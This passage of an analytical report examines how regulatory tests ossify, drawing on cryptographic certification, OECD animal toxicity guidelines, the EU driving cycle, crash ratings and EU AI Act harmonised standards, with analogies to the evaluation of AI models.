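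Vendors don't necessarily submit updates even when a route is open to them. In March 2026, Chainguard promised to submit an update for every catalogued flaw in its own certified module, however minor, and called this an industry first. If this sales claim is correct, no other vendor had made the same commitment.

### AI models that change after testing

AI developers also change their products after testing, by training a model further, rewriting its standing instructions, adding a filter or connecting it to new tools. If a rule tied approval to the exact version tested, a developer that found a new way around its model's safeguards would face the same problem as OpenSSL. It could keep offering the approved model with a known weakness or switch to a repaired one without approval. Experience with FIPS 140 suggests that some developers would leave the weakness unfixed, and that the wait for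 review could matter more than the time spent testing.

Small changes are harder to isolate in an AI model than in cryptographic software. OpenSSL could confine certification to one module and fix 51 of 57 flaws without changing it. An AI model's abilities and habits are spread through the same numerical weights, so training that fixes one behaviour can unintentionally alter others. A filter outside the model is easier to treat as a separate part. Lighter review for small fixes to the model itself would be harder to justify than it is in cryptography, because the developer can't easily show that a fix is small.

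Automated retesting also works less well for AI. An encryption algorithm has one correct output for each input, so a computer can check whether a patched module still works. A developer can rerun an AI benchmark automatically, often within hours, but a good score is much weaker evidence that the model is safe. People need time to red-team a model, and the attacks that worked on the old version may not be the ones that matter for the new version.

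Customers also have less control over which version of an AI model they use. An agency can keep a certified copy of OpenSSL on its own servers for years, but many AI models run on the developer's servers, where the developer can replace the model for everyone at once. This gets fixes to customers quickly. However, a customer who wants to stay with the tested version may not be able to, and may not know the model has changed.

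## Animal toxicity tests in OECD guidelines

Toxicity testing is a fairly clean example of ossification because a chemical's effects don't change. Ethanol does the same thing to an eye today as it did in 1944, whereas Windows and OpenSSL changed faster than anyone could certify them. If regulators still rely on an outdated test for eye damage, the cause must lie in the test and the rules around it.

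The best-known test methods come from the OECD, an organisation of industrialised countries that publishes guidelines for testing chemicals. It adopted its first guidelines in 1981, including two animal tests that were already decades old.

### The LD50 and the Draize test

The LD50 test dates from 1927. The LD50 is the dose, in milligrams per kilogram of body weight, that kills half the animals given it. To estimate it, a laboratory gives groups of rodents different doses and counts the deaths. By this measure, a substance with an LD50 of 5 mg/kg is 400 times as poisonous as one with an LD50 of 2,000 mg/kg. Regulators use the figure to sort chemicals into hazard classes and decide on warning labels.

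John Draize and two colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published their eye test in 1944. *The Isolated Chicken Eye test to replace the Draize test in rabbits* (Prinsen, Hendriksen and colleagues, 2017) describes the procedure. A technician pulls down a rabbit's lower eyelid, puts a tenth of a millilitre of the substance behind it and holds the lids shut for at least a second. The other eye serves as a control. Over the next three days, observers score the cloudiness of the cornea, damage to the iris, and redness and swelling of the surrounding membrane. They may follow the rabbit for three weeks to see whether the eye heals. When the FDA adopted the test in 1961, people already knew the grading was subjective, and three years later the agency issued an illustrated guide to make observers more consistent.

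In 1980 the campaigner Henry Spira bought a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* asking how many rabbits the cosmetics company Revlon blinded. Revlon and its competitors soon gave money that led to a research centre on alternatives at Johns Hopkins University. The OECD still adopted the Draize eye test as Test Guideline 405 in 1981. The guideline stated that its results applied to people only to a limited degree, and that albino rabbits were usually more sensitive than humans. Most of the later changes reduced the rabbits' suffering. In 2002, for example, the OECD let laboratories rinse solids from the eye after one hour instead of 24.

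### Twenty-one years of Test Guideline 401

The LD50 test became Test Guideline 401, which at first required 30 animals per test. A 1987 update cut the number to 20. OECD's *Proposal for the Updating of Three Guidelines* (2001) concedes that the test was designed without real consideration of how to avoid unnecessary suffering.

OECD's *Acute Oral Toxicity* (2001) dates the first alternative to July 1992. A copy of the second alternative's text, OECD's *Acute Oral Toxicity* (2023), dates it to March 1996, and by 1999 there was a third. All three use fewer animals because the laboratory doses only a few at a time and uses each result to choose the next dose. Under Guideline 425, for instance, the laboratory usually doses one animal at a time and soon gets close to the LD50. The next animal gets about 3.2 times as much if the last one survived, or about a third as much if it died.

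OECD's *Guidance Document on Acute Oral Toxicity Testing* (2001) compares the methods:

| Guideline | What the laboratory looks for | Animals per test | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 401, conventional LD50 test | Deaths | At least 20 | – |
| 420, fixed dose procedure | Clear signs of poisoning | 5 to 7 | 1 |
| 423, acute toxic class method | Deaths | About 7 | 2 to 3 |
| 425, up-and-down procedure | Deaths | 6 to 9 | 2 to 3 |

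Despite these savings, Guideline 401 stayed in force for more than ten years after the OECD adopted the first alternative. Guidelines 420 and 423 gave only a range for the LD50, which was enough to choose a warning label in most countries. But some members still had reasons to keep the old test. Some authorities wanted a single figure with a margin of error, and some regulatory systems used such figures to calculate the toxicity of mixtures. At least one country wanted tests at 5,000 mg/kg for certain products that the general public would handle.

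In June 1999, officials concluded that the alternatives couldn't meet all of these needs. They acknowledged that Guideline 401 couldn't always meet them either, so for a time they held the replacements to a higher standard than the test in force. The OECD revised all three alternatives, adopted the new versions in December 2001 and deleted Guideline 401 on 17 December 2002.

### Why companies keep to the listed test

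The OECD's members have a strong reason to agree on test methods. Under the *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981), a study that follows a listed guideline and the OECD's rules on laboratory practice "shall be accepted" in every member country. A regulator may interpret the results differently, but it can't demand that the company repeat the study. Avoiding repeat studies means fewer animals are killed, and a 2019 estimate put the savings for governments and industry at more than €309 million a year.

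A study that uses a method not listed in the OECD guidelines has no guarantee of acceptance across countries. Suppose a company wants to sell a chemical in ten countries, and each regulator has a 90% chance of accepting a new method, independently of the others. The chance that all ten accept it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The company will probably have to pay for the listed test as well, so it may as well run only that test from the start.

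Deleting a guideline reverses this incentive. Studies that began under Guideline 401 before the deletion date kept their protection. Regulators could refuse studies begun later, and OECD warned that companies might have to repeat them with one of the three alternatives. Laboratories had one year to learn the new methods, after which companies took a commercial risk if they used the old test.

Adding a better method without deleting the old one achieves much less, because both then have the same protection. The decision's list of amendments from 1983 to 2019 contains 128 new guidelines and only nine deletions. The OECD updates its collection almost every year, so the system as a whole is far from frozen, but individual tests can remain in it for a long time.

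### Judging a new test by the old one

Before the OECD lists a new method, somebody has to validate it by showing that it is reliable and measures the right thing. There was little human data on eye irritation, so validators compared new methods with the Draize rabbit test. In an early European study, they could not ethically justify repeating the rabbit tests, so they used old results from the literature. If a new method disagreed with the Draize test, that counted as an error in the new method.

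This works only if the rabbit test gives the same answer twice. Luechtefeld, Maertens and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of Draize Eye Irritation Testing and its Prediction*, checked this with safety data that companies had submitted under European chemicals law. They found 9,782 Draize studies on only 3,420 substances. For 491 substances with at least two studies and a usable result, they calculated how often a second test matched the first:

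| First result | Same result in another test | Non-irritant in another test | Substances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious or irreversible damage (category 1) | 73% | 10.4% | 46 |
| Reversible irritation (category 2A) | 32.9% | 59.4% | 138 |
| Mild reversible irritation (category 2B) | 15.5% | 80.2% | 86 |
| Non-irritant | 93.9% | 93.9% | 400 |

If the Draize test were submitted as a replacement for itself, it would put 27% of the severe irritants in a lower category. If it only had to separate irritants from non-irritants, it would correctly identify roughly 42% of the irritants (weighting each row by its number of substances) and 94% of the non-irritants. Its balanced accuracy, the average of these two rates, would be about 68%. Two simple computer models in the same study, which predicted eye irritation from a chemical's other known hazards, scored 68% and 73%.

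A better method than the Draize test could score higher, but its apparent accuracy would still have a ceiling. To simplify, suppose the rabbit test has only two possible results and is right 84% of the time, with random errors. Two rabbit tests then agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.84² + 0.16² = 73% of the time. A new method as accurate as the rabbit test would also agree with it 73% of the time. A method that never made a mistake would agree 84% of the time, and the validation report would count the other 16% as the new method's errors, so a rule that required 90% agreement would reject it.

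The real figures are rougher than this. Luechtefeld and colleagues used software to read the companies' free-text conclusions, and it could classify only 491 of the 1,279 retested substances with confidence. About a fifth of the 9,782 studies carried over results from similar chemicals instead of reporting new rabbit tests. Several of the researchers also worked at the Johns Hopkins centre, whose purpose is to find alternatives to animal tests. Regulators, however, had considered the rabbit test reproducible enough to cut the minimum number of rabbits from six to three, according to a draft summary by ICCVAM, the US committee that reviews alternative methods.

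Still, others have reported similar problems. In 1971, Carrol Weil and Robert Scala reported large differences between laboratories. *Human relevance of in vivo and in vitro skin irritation tests* (Raabe and Costin, 2024) cites analyses that put the reproducibility of Draize's skin test below 50% for mild and moderate reactions. Gabbert et al. (2020) write that poor repeatability had long been acknowledged as a problem, but that researchers had only just begun to study it systematically.

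Random errors in the old test limit how well a new method can score, while systematic errors can raise the score of a method that shares them. Prinsen and colleagues, who developed a test using eyes from slaughtered animals, expected pig eyes to be the best choice because they resemble human ones. But the new test had to match the Draize rabbit test, so they wanted a cornea like a rabbit's. A rabbit's cornea is about 0.4 mm thick, a human's about 0.53 mm and a pig's 0.6 to 0.7 mm. They chose chickens, whose corneas are about as thick as a rabbit's. The need to match the rabbit counted heavily against pig eyes, though they also had practical drawbacks, including a cornea too thick for the measuring device.

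Rabbits also have a third eyelid, which can wipe a water-repellent substance off the eye before it does much damage. In the early European study, four such substances irritated isolated eyes but not living rabbits. The validators counted these results as overpredictions, although people have no third eyelid to protect them.

An AI standard could create the same problem if it accepted a new evaluation only after the evaluation had reproduced the results of a listed benchmark. Unlike toxicologists, evaluators can rerun a benchmark many times without harming animals, so they could measure how consistent its results are before using it to judge another test.

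### How long replacements took

The chicken eye test developed from a method for testing severe irritants on eyes taken from dead rabbits, which a team led by A.B.G. Burton published in 1981. The chicken version appeared in 1993. The OECD adopted it in 2009, but only for identifying severe irritants, and extended it to non-irritants in 2013, 20 years after it first appeared.

A similar test on cow corneas had been published by 1992 and also became a guideline in 2009, at least 17 years later. Neither test fully replaced the Draize test on rabbits. According to Prinsen and colleagues, a chemical that the chicken test placed between "severe" and "non-irritant" still needed the Draize test in 2017.

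Results from two rabbits helped delay the chicken test's extension. Reviewers objected that the test had cleared two substances that later seemed to cause severe damage in rabbits. One was a durable paint for ships' hulls, which had stuck to a single rabbit's cornea. One rabbit exposed to the other substance had lasting symptoms, which Prinsen and colleagues attribute to an infection. After a re-evaluation, the test's rate of wrongly cleared chemicals fell from 6% to 1%. Prinsen and colleagues were defending their own method, but the OECD's experts also recognised the rabbit test's limits at a meeting in 2012, and the extension followed the next year.

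Laboratory skin tests got further. Horst Spielmann, a German toxicologist who worked on their validation, reports that in April 2007 a European scientific committee endorsed a test using a layer of lab-grown human skin cells as a replacement for the Draize skin test on rabbits. The OECD guideline that would protect the new test's results internationally was still only planned. In 2017, Prinsen and colleagues described laboratory tests as having replaced the Draize skin test.

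These are only a few cases, and all ended in adoption, so they don't show how many good methods developers abandoned or how many bad ones the process rightly stopped.

### The FDA changes its rules

Medicines come under different rules, which don't require the OECD's oral toxicity tests. But the FDA's regulations referred to animal tests when describing the safety evidence a company needs before giving a new drug to people. In 2022 Congress changed the underlying law to recognise both non-animal methods and animal studies as possible sources of this evidence.

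The regulations kept their old wording for almost four more years. In July 2026 the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) listed a bill that would give the government one year to replace "animal" with "nonclinical" in them. The FDA (2026) made this change itself on 21 September, in a rule that also covers biological products such as vaccines. The rule removes wording that could suggest that only animal data are acceptable. It does not prohibit animal studies or change the standard of evidence. When the FDA issued the rule, it promised to withdraw it and start a slower process if it received significant objections.

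The agency's roadmap of April 2025 is more ambitious, aiming to make animal testing the exception in drug development by 2030, and possibly by 2028. Fierce Biotech's *FDA celebrates progress to end animal testing* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the FDA declared it had met its first-year goals. Its achievements included a database of non-animal methods and draft guidance to limit tests of antibody drugs on primates. The agency still listed tracking changes in animal use as a next step, so it had yet to show how many animals the roadmap had spared.

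Draft guidance from March 2026 may matter more for ossification, because it concerns how to validate a new method. Mondaq's *FDA And NIH Take Actions To Reduce Reliance On Animal Testing* (2026) lists the guidance's four considerations: context of use, relevance to human biology, technical characterisation, and fitness for purpose. Agreement with an animal test isn't one of them, although an FDA reviewer could presumably still ask for it. A developer selling a drug abroad must also satisfy other countries' regulators, and RAPS's *Experts say FDA's plan to reduce animal testing is already seeing success* (2026) mentions international harmonisation as a remaining challenge.

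Both sides of the public argument over the roadmap have relied on a weak statistic. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said that more than 90% of drugs that pass animal studies never win approval. The National Association for Biomedical Research, which defends animal studies, replied that only 9.6% of drugs tested in humans win approval, so human trials do no better. But drugs normally pass animal studies before they enter human trials, so both sides are citing much the same failure rate. That rate includes drugs that were safe but didn't work, and it leaves out the dangerous ones that animal tests stopped. The association also asked for the success rate of drugs developed with non-animal methods alone, which is a fair request.

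### Did the delay protect people?

Regulators defend slow replacement mainly by arguing that it protects the public from unproven methods. If a new test misses a chemical that damages eyes, somebody may lose their sight. An unnecessary Draize test hurts rabbits and costs money, but it doesn't put the public at risk.

Some of the evidence supports this. In the 1990s, the European Commission and the British Home Office tested nine alternatives to the Draize test. The results were poor, and the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Validation of alternatives to ocular irritancy tests* calls the process "considerably more complicated than expected". If the OECD had listed one of the nine then, Mutual Acceptance of Data would have protected that test as firmly as it protected the Draize test. The long argument over Guideline 401 also improved its replacements, because the revised versions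 covered uses that the originals had not. But all three replacements are still likely to perform poorly for chemicals whose death rate rises only slowly with the dose.

However, the methods did poorly in the 1990s partly because the study compared them with a summary score for damage to the rabbits' eyes, which Prinsen later found to correspond poorly with the hazard classes that regulators use. The FDA had adopted the Draize test in 1961 despite a known grading problem, without holding it to a comparable standard.

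The defence is much weaker where a new method would replace only part of the rabbit test. Suppose a laboratory first tests a chemical on a chicken eye. If the eye is severely damaged, the chemical gets the strictest warning and no rabbit is needed. Otherwise, the laboratory runs the Draize test. A severe irritant that the chicken test misses still goes to a rabbit, so the worst likely mistake is a warning label that is too strict. The US reviewers found that the chicken test missed between a third and 70% of severe irritants among alcohols, surfactants and solids, though some of these groups had as few as two chemicals. Those misses matter far less in a first step than they would if the chicken test replaced the rabbit test entirely, when they would be alarming.

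The OECD had accepted this reasoning long before it acted on it. From 1987, laboratories following Guideline 405 did not have to test a chemical on rabbits if a well-validated alternative had already identified it as a severe irritant. The OECD did not adopt the chicken and cow tests for that purpose until 2009.

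## Two car tests: the European driving cycle and the Euro NCAP crash rating

Carmakers can redesign their cars to do better in a test, which isn't possible with ethanol in an eye test. Since the late 1990s, European carmakers have faced two tests. The law required a laboratory test of fuel use and emissions, which barely changed for two decades and became badly misleading. Most popular models also went through crash tests for a consumer rating called Euro NCAP, and these became harder every few years. The same companies prepared for both, so their honesty or skill can't explain why the tests turned out so differently.

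### A driving cycle from the 1970s

The fuel test was the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC). A car ran on rollers in a laboratory and followed a fixed pattern of speeds while instruments measured its exhaust. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, later documented the test's failings year by year. ICCT (2014) traces the first version to the early European emission rules of the 1960s and 1970s. That version covered only city driving at up to 50 km/h and measured air pollutants but not carbon dioxide (CO2). In the 1990s the EU added a faster section that reached 120 km/h for 11 seconds.

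DieselNet, a technical reference site, describes the final procedure. The car first stood for at least six hours at 20–30°C. It then drove the city pattern four times without a break and the faster section once. The whole drive covered 11 km in 20 minutes.

According to *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019), the EU set mandatory CO2 targets for new cars in 2009 because voluntary commitments had achieved little in about ten years. Manufacturers whose official NEDC results missed the targets faced penalties, and many member states also based car taxes on the same figures.

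Manufacturers could lower that result without breaking the rules. Before the laboratory test, they let a car coast on a track to measure how much the air and tyres slowed it. The laboratory then set its rollers to match this resistance, so a car that rolled more freely on the track would burn less fuel on the rollers. Automotive IQ's *September 2017 and the world might be a shade greener* reports that manufacturers modified cars for these coastdown runs. They also set test conditions near the favourable end of the permitted range, which was wide because the rules still allowed for the imprecise equipment of the 1970s.

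Small allowances add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a manufacturer finds six permitted adjustments and each lowers measured fuel use by 4%. Together they reduce it to 0.96⁶, or 78%, of its original value. Real fuel use is then 28% above the official figure, although no single adjustment looks like a serious abuse.

Volkswagen's diesel fraud, which came to light in 2015, was different. Its cars contained illegal software that recognised a test and cut nitrogen oxide emissions only during it.

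### Measuring the gap

The ICCT defined the gap as the difference between real and official CO2 emissions, divided by the official value. CO2 emissions are proportional to fuel use, so a car that officially burns 5 litres per 100 km but actually burns 7 has a gap of 40%.

No official body in Europe was measuring real fuel use on a large scale, so the researchers collected data from wherever they could. One of the main sources was Spritmonitor, a German website where drivers record how much fuel they buy and how far they drive. For each of about 186,000 cars, the researchers divided total fuel by total distance and compared the result with the official figure. Fuel card companies supplied data on company cars, and motoring magazines supplied their own test results. The 2019 edition covered about 1.3 million cars from 15 sources in eight countries.

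That edition estimated that the gap grew from 8% for cars of 2001 to 39% for those of 2017. Earlier editions gave slightly higher figures. ICCT (2016) reported an increase from roughly 9% in 2001 to 42% in 2015. ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road* (2017) put the 2016 gap at 42% as well, but the next edition lowered that figure to 40%.

People who record every tank of fuel may drive differently from everyone else, but that bias could produce a growing gap only if the bias itself grew over time, and a German survey designed to represent the whole population gave similar results. In 2017 the gap was 42% for company cars and 36% for private ones, probably because company cars spend more time at high speed.

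The gap reflects more than gaming. Real drivers use air conditioning, which stayed off in the test. Some technologies, such as systems that switch off the engine when the car stops, save more fuel in the test than on the road. A manufacturer that fits one may be gaming the test, saving its customers fuel, or both. Even a strict laboratory test would leave some gap, because no single driving pattern matches everyone's.

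The growth of the gap is better evidence. Tietge and colleagues report that changes in driving habits and the use of biofuels can't account for it. The fall in the official figure can't explain it either, though it makes a constant difference larger as a percentage. In the Spritmonitor data, real emissions in 2001 were about 12 grams per kilometre (g/km) above the official average. If that difference had stayed the same, the gap in 2017 would have been 10%.

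The gap also tended to jump when a manufacturer launched a new generation of a model, which would need new official figures. Tietge and colleagues cite one study that attributes more than half of the gap to tolerances and flexibilities in the laboratory test, and another that attributes more than a third to manufacturers submitting lower resistance values than independent organisations measured. These shares may overlap, so they shouldn't be added, but they suggest that manufacturers' use of the rules mattered more than new technology.

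Tietge and colleagues also estimated the EU's real average emissions by applying the gap among Spritmonitor drivers:

| Year | Official average (g/km) | Estimated real average (g/km) |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 170 | 182 |
| 2009 | 146 | 172 |
| 2017 | 119 | 163 |

Official emissions fell by 30% and real ones by only 10%. Real emissions fell no faster in the eight years after the mandatory targets than in the eight years before. This comparison may slightly understate the targets' effect, because most of the earlier fall came between 2007 and 2009, when manufacturers may already have been preparing for them. Still, the system rewarded exploiting the test, because a manufacturer that reported realistic figures had to spend more to reach the same target.

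The gap stopped growing after 2015. Manufacturers had met that year's target two years early, and the next wasn't due until 2020, so they had less reason to push the official figures down. They may also have used up the available allowances. Tietge and colleagues couldn't tell which explanation mattered more.

### The replacement begins to drift

The first formal text of the NEDC's successor dates from 2013, after four years of work, according to TransportPolicy.net's page *Worldwide Harmonized Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP)*. The EU applied the new test to new models from September 2017 and to all new cars a year later. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Latest updates (October 2017)* (2017) describes a longer drive of about 23 km in 30 minutes, with more varied conditions and no prescribed gear changes.

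The long-overdue switch to the WLTP made official figures more realistic, but the gap soon began to widen again. e-mc2.gr's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds* reports ICCT estimates that the gap for cars registered in Germany rose from 8% in 2018 to 14% in 2022. Both figures are far below the NEDC's 39%, but 14% is well above the 8% estimated for 2001, the first year in the ICCT's series.

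### A crash rating with a timetable

In the mid-1990s, European law required only one full-scale crash test, in which a car hit a rigid block head-on and testers checked only whether the steering column moved too far. Car safety law had gone almost 20 years without significant change, according to Road Safety Awards' *The European New Car Assessment Programme*. Government researchers had already developed better tests, and the UK transport department used them to start Euro NCAP with Swedish, motoring and consumer organisations.

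Euro NCAP published its first results, for seven small cars, in February 1997. That July a Volvo earned four stars, then the maximum, although some critics had said the criteria were so severe that no car ever could. This account comes from *The European New Car Assessment Programme* (2016), by van Ratingen, Williams and colleagues. They work for Euro NCAP or its member organisations and tend to give it the benefit of the doubt.

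Euro NCAP had 12 governing members in 2016, including six national governments, motoring clubs, a consumer federation and an insurance research centre. Carmakers weren't members, but they helped to develop some of the methods. Euro NCAP's *The Car Selection Explained* says that each member pays to test at least one model a year and that carmakers can pay to have their own cars tested under the same procedure.

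Manufacturer funding creates a conflict of interest, so it matters who chooses the car. Euro NCAP generally buys cars anonymously from dealers, or picks them at random from early production if the model isn't on sale yet. This gives a manufacturer much less chance to prepare a special car than it had before an NEDC coastdown run.

Euro NCAP changes its rating on a schedule that manufacturers know in advance. *European NCAP Program Developments to Address Driver Distraction, Drowsiness and Sudden Sickness* describes updates about every two years, with a roadmap for major changes every five. The 2022 roadmap changed this to a three-year cycle, and *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme* lists updates in 2026, 2029 and 2032.

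Euro NCAP changed its crash rating in 2009 to deal with saturation. The first car had earned five stars for occupant protection in 2001, and many others had done so by 2007. The press was losing interest, and the high scores drew attention away from poor pedestrian protection. Euro NCAP combined its separate ratings into one, included crash-avoidance technology in the rating and set minimum scores in each area. Van Ratingen, Schram and Williams report in *Looking Ahead* that three- and four-star results then became more common, especially among smaller cars.

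Carmakers gamed Euro NCAP too. In its frontal crash test, the dummies' knees always hit the same small areas of the dashboard. Manufacturers generally kept those areas free of hazards but often left hard structures elsewhere, especially around the steering column. Real people vary in height and sitting position, and accident researchers found that their knees could hit almost any part of the dashboard within reach. Euro NCAP inspected the whole area and deducted points for hazards outside the places the dummies' knees hit.

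The choice of car was another weakness. Euro NCAP tested the best-selling version of each model, but manufacturers sold versions with less safety equipment in some countries, often in central and eastern Europe. In 2007 Euro NCAP began to require the same equipment across the EU, and it reached full coverage in 2012.

The 2026 rules, announced in Euro NCAP (2025), continue in this direction. Frontal crash tests will cover a wider range of body sizes, partly through computer simulation, and testers will also drive cars on public roads. A system that prevents crashes on a track but annoys drivers with its warnings will score lower, since drivers are likely to switch it off.

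Accident data suggest that the ratings reflect how well cars protect people in real crashes. Van Ratingen and colleagues cite a study in which each additional star was associated with a 12% lower risk of severe or fatal injury in collisions between cars. In German accident records, pedestrians hit by cars with 22 points for pedestrian protection were 35% less likely to die than those hit by cars with 5 points. These correlations are far better evidence than the Common Criteria programme had for its security certificates, though they don't show that Euro NCAP caused the improvement.

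### Why a rating is easier to tighten

According to SWOV, the Dutch road safety institute, a car that only meets the legal approval requirements earns no Euro NCAP stars. The manufacturer can still sell it. Making the Euro NCAP test harder may reduce sales of cars with disappointing results, whereas making an approval test harder may force manufacturers to redesign cars or stop selling them. Lawmakers therefore have to give more notice and can expect more resistance. Kelley Blue Book's *45 Vehicles Win Top IIHS Safety Award* similarly notes that the US federal regulator must follow a lengthy process that includes industry input.

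The NEDC was even harder to change because governments had based other rules on it. A stricter test would raise the official emissions of an unchanged car, increase its tax in many countries, and put its manufacturer further from the EU target.

Unlike ratings, legal tests can keep the worst cars off the market. In *Crashing Cars To Save Lives*, Ward, the head of Global NCAP, credits the EU's legal crash tests of 1998 with halving deaths among vehicle occupants, though Euro NCAP started at almost the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate. *Euro NCAP*, by the European road safety group ETSC, argues that voluntary ratings are no substitute for legislation and that lawmakers should use the 2026 protocols as a model.

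Pedestrian protection shows the limits of a rating. Euro NCAP at first scored it separately, so carmakers could neglect it without losing stars for occupant safety, and they made only modest progress. Scores improved markedly after 2009, when Euro NCAP included pedestrian protection in the overall rating and the EU adopted a new regulation on it.

### The side nobody tested

In the US, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), funded by car insurers, runs its own crash ratings. In 2012 it introduced the small-overlap test, in which a car hits a barrier at 40 mph with only the outer 25% of its front, as it might hit a tree or pole. The impact misses most of the structure that normally absorbs a frontal crash, and most models did badly at first. By 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned a good rating.

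IIHS had tested only the driver's side. For a study published in June 2016, it crashed seven small SUVs on the passenger's side, all with good driver-side ratings. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that only one performed at a good level, while three were acceptable, two marginal and one poor. The poor one was the 2015 Toyota RAV4, whose passenger compartment caved in by up to 13 inches more than on the driver's side and whose door came open.

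Two of the SUVs looked different on the driver's and passenger's sides once engineers removed the bumper covers. Another two looked symmetrical but still protected the passenger much less than the driver, probably because the manufacturer had used stronger or thicker material on the driver's side.

Manufacturers had some legitimate reasons to favor the driver's side. Every car in use has a driver but not always a passenger, and IIHS had encouraged manufacturers to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more vehicles quickly. Cars are also somewhat asymmetrical, partly because the structures around the steering wheel and pedals can brace the driver's side. Seven vehicles are too few to estimate how common the problem was, but a 13-inch difference is hard to attribute to chance.

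IIHS also crashed two of the SUVs in its older moderate-overlap test, which covers 40% of the car's width. Both SUVs, one of them the RAV4, protected the passenger about as well as the driver. Carmakers sell many models worldwide, and countries that drive on the left run similar tests on the other side of the car, so carmakers had a reason to strengthen both sides. Only IIHS ran the small-overlap test.

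IIHS already had a simpler way to prevent this. Kelsey Mays reported for Cars.com that IIHS chose the left or right side at random in its roof-strength test, so manufacturers had to reinforce both. IIHS was considering the same approach for small-overlap crashes, but instead it introduced a separate passenger-side rating in October 2017, 16 months after publishing the study. It required a good or acceptable passenger-side result for its top award.

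In the first group, ten of 13 midsize cars earned a good rating, according to IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017). The following April, five of seven small SUVs earned one, according to FenderBender's *IIHS Rates Five Small SUVs Good* (2018). IIHS noticed that many of the midsize cars had improved passenger airbags, seemingly designed for its test. This is still optimising for a test, but it also protects passengers who previously had less protection.

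### What kept the crash tests current

Carmakers optimised for all three tests. Euro NCAP and IIHS found the resulting weaknesses in their crash tests and fixed them within years, while the weaknesses in the NEDC grew for well over a decade. A published timetable helped Euro NCAP, but it can't fully explain the difference, because IIHS responded to its own research without waiting for a scheduled revision.

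The crash testers also looked for evidence outside the test. Accident researchers saw which parts of the dashboard injured people's knees, and IIHS deliberately ran a crash that manufacturers hadn't prepared for. For fuel use, ICCT published its first analysis of the gap in 2012, three years after the EU attached penalties to the NEDC. An AI developer judged only on a fixed benchmark could open up a similar gap, and people might take just as long to notice it.

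The testers' interests probably mattered as well. Insurers fund IIHS and pay for injuries, so they lose money if a good rating doesn't mean a safer car. Euro NCAP loses its audience if every car gets five stars. The NEDC remained compulsory no matter how little buyers could learn from it, and governments that wanted to meet climate targets on paper had little reason to replace it quickly.

The EU has since begun to check its fuel test against real driving. All new cars from 2021 must have a meter that records their fuel use, and ICCT has analysed such data for about 8 million cars. The European Commission must report the gap between test results and real driving every year. In 2027 it must also assess whether, from 2030, it could adjust each manufacturer's official average to reflect its cars' performance on the road. If it makes that adjustment, a manufacturer would gain much less from a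 flattering laboratory result.

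## Harmonised standards under the EU AI Act

EU lawmakers adopted the AI Act's legal duties in 2024 and left standards bodies to work out afterwards how companies could show compliance. The EU's fuel test, by contrast, was already decades old when lawmakers attached penalties to it.

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems cover software that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness, for example, and AI in products such as medical devices. These systems must be accurate, robust and secure, but the law doesn't specify a test or a passing score. It states the essential requirements, and harmonised standards supply the technical details. The EU has regulated many products this way since 1985, as the European Commission explained in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel,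 2025), which draws on interviews with 23 European organisations that develop AI applications, calls these standards the cornerstone of efficient compliance with the AI Act. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for general-purpose models and had pointed their developers to a code of practice instead.

### From a request to the Official Journal

The European Commission starts the process with a standardisation request. It sent its AI request, M/593, to the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law. An amended request, M/613, followed in June 2025. The Commission lists ten requested areas, including risk management, datasets, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

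A joint committee called JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, writes the drafts. National standards bodies appoint its experts. Commission officials attend meetings and point out where a draft departs from the law, but they don't write the text and have no power over its technical content if it meets the legal requirements. Each draft then goes through these steps:

1. The Commission assesses the draft before the public enquiry.
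2. In the enquiry, national members vote and anyone can send comments. The draft needs enough members in favour, and these must represent enough of the population.
3. The national members normally hold a formal vote on the final text.
4. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard. The Commission assesses it again and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal. Only then does the presumption of conformity apply.

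The Commission's checklist influences which tests can be included in a harmonised standard. The standard's text must leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests must be reproducible. These demands are reasonable for a document with legal effects, but they favour benchmarks over red teaming, which is harder to reproduce. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts against the checklist in February 2025, one of the main problems it found was the level of detail in the technical requirements.

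### Changing a cited standard

If a company follows a harmonised standard cited in the EU's Official Journal, an authority that doubts the company's system has to prove that it breaks the law. An inspector can't demand a different test just because it is better.

The European Parliament or a member state can object that a cited standard doesn't fully satisfy the legal requirements. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. A researcher who invents a better test can't start this procedure. Even a member state would have to argue that the old test falls short of what the law requires, which is harder than showing that a better one exists.

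CEN and CENELEC can also revise the standard, but the new version has no legal effect until the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/284* (2026) gives an example from construction products. In July 2021 the Commission requested new and revised standards for heating appliances, and CEN revised a 1998 standard for oil stoves, among others. The Commission cited the new version in February 2026, four and a half years after the request, and the old one remains valid until February 2027.

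The cement standard EN 197-1 has fared worse. Its revision has dragged on for more than a decade, according to Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium and writes about AI standards. He says the cement industry had to pursue alternative approaches, and suggests that AI may be harder to standardise. EN 197-1 mainly sets out what common cements may contain, so it is an example of a stalled revision, not a bad test. Construction law also requires manufacturers to use the methods in cited standards, whereas an AI company may prove compliance in another way. But if revising a standard for a material as familiar as cement can take ten years, the promise of a later revision isn't a good reason to accept a weak AI test now.

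### Missed deadlines and a faster procedure

CEN and CENELEC originally had until April 2025 to deliver the AI standards. The European Parliament Research briefing *AI Act*, last updated in October 2026, reports that they missed this deadline and an extended deadline of August 2025. Slides shown to the Council of the EU give the extended deadline as August 2026. Most of the standards were late whichever extended date is correct.

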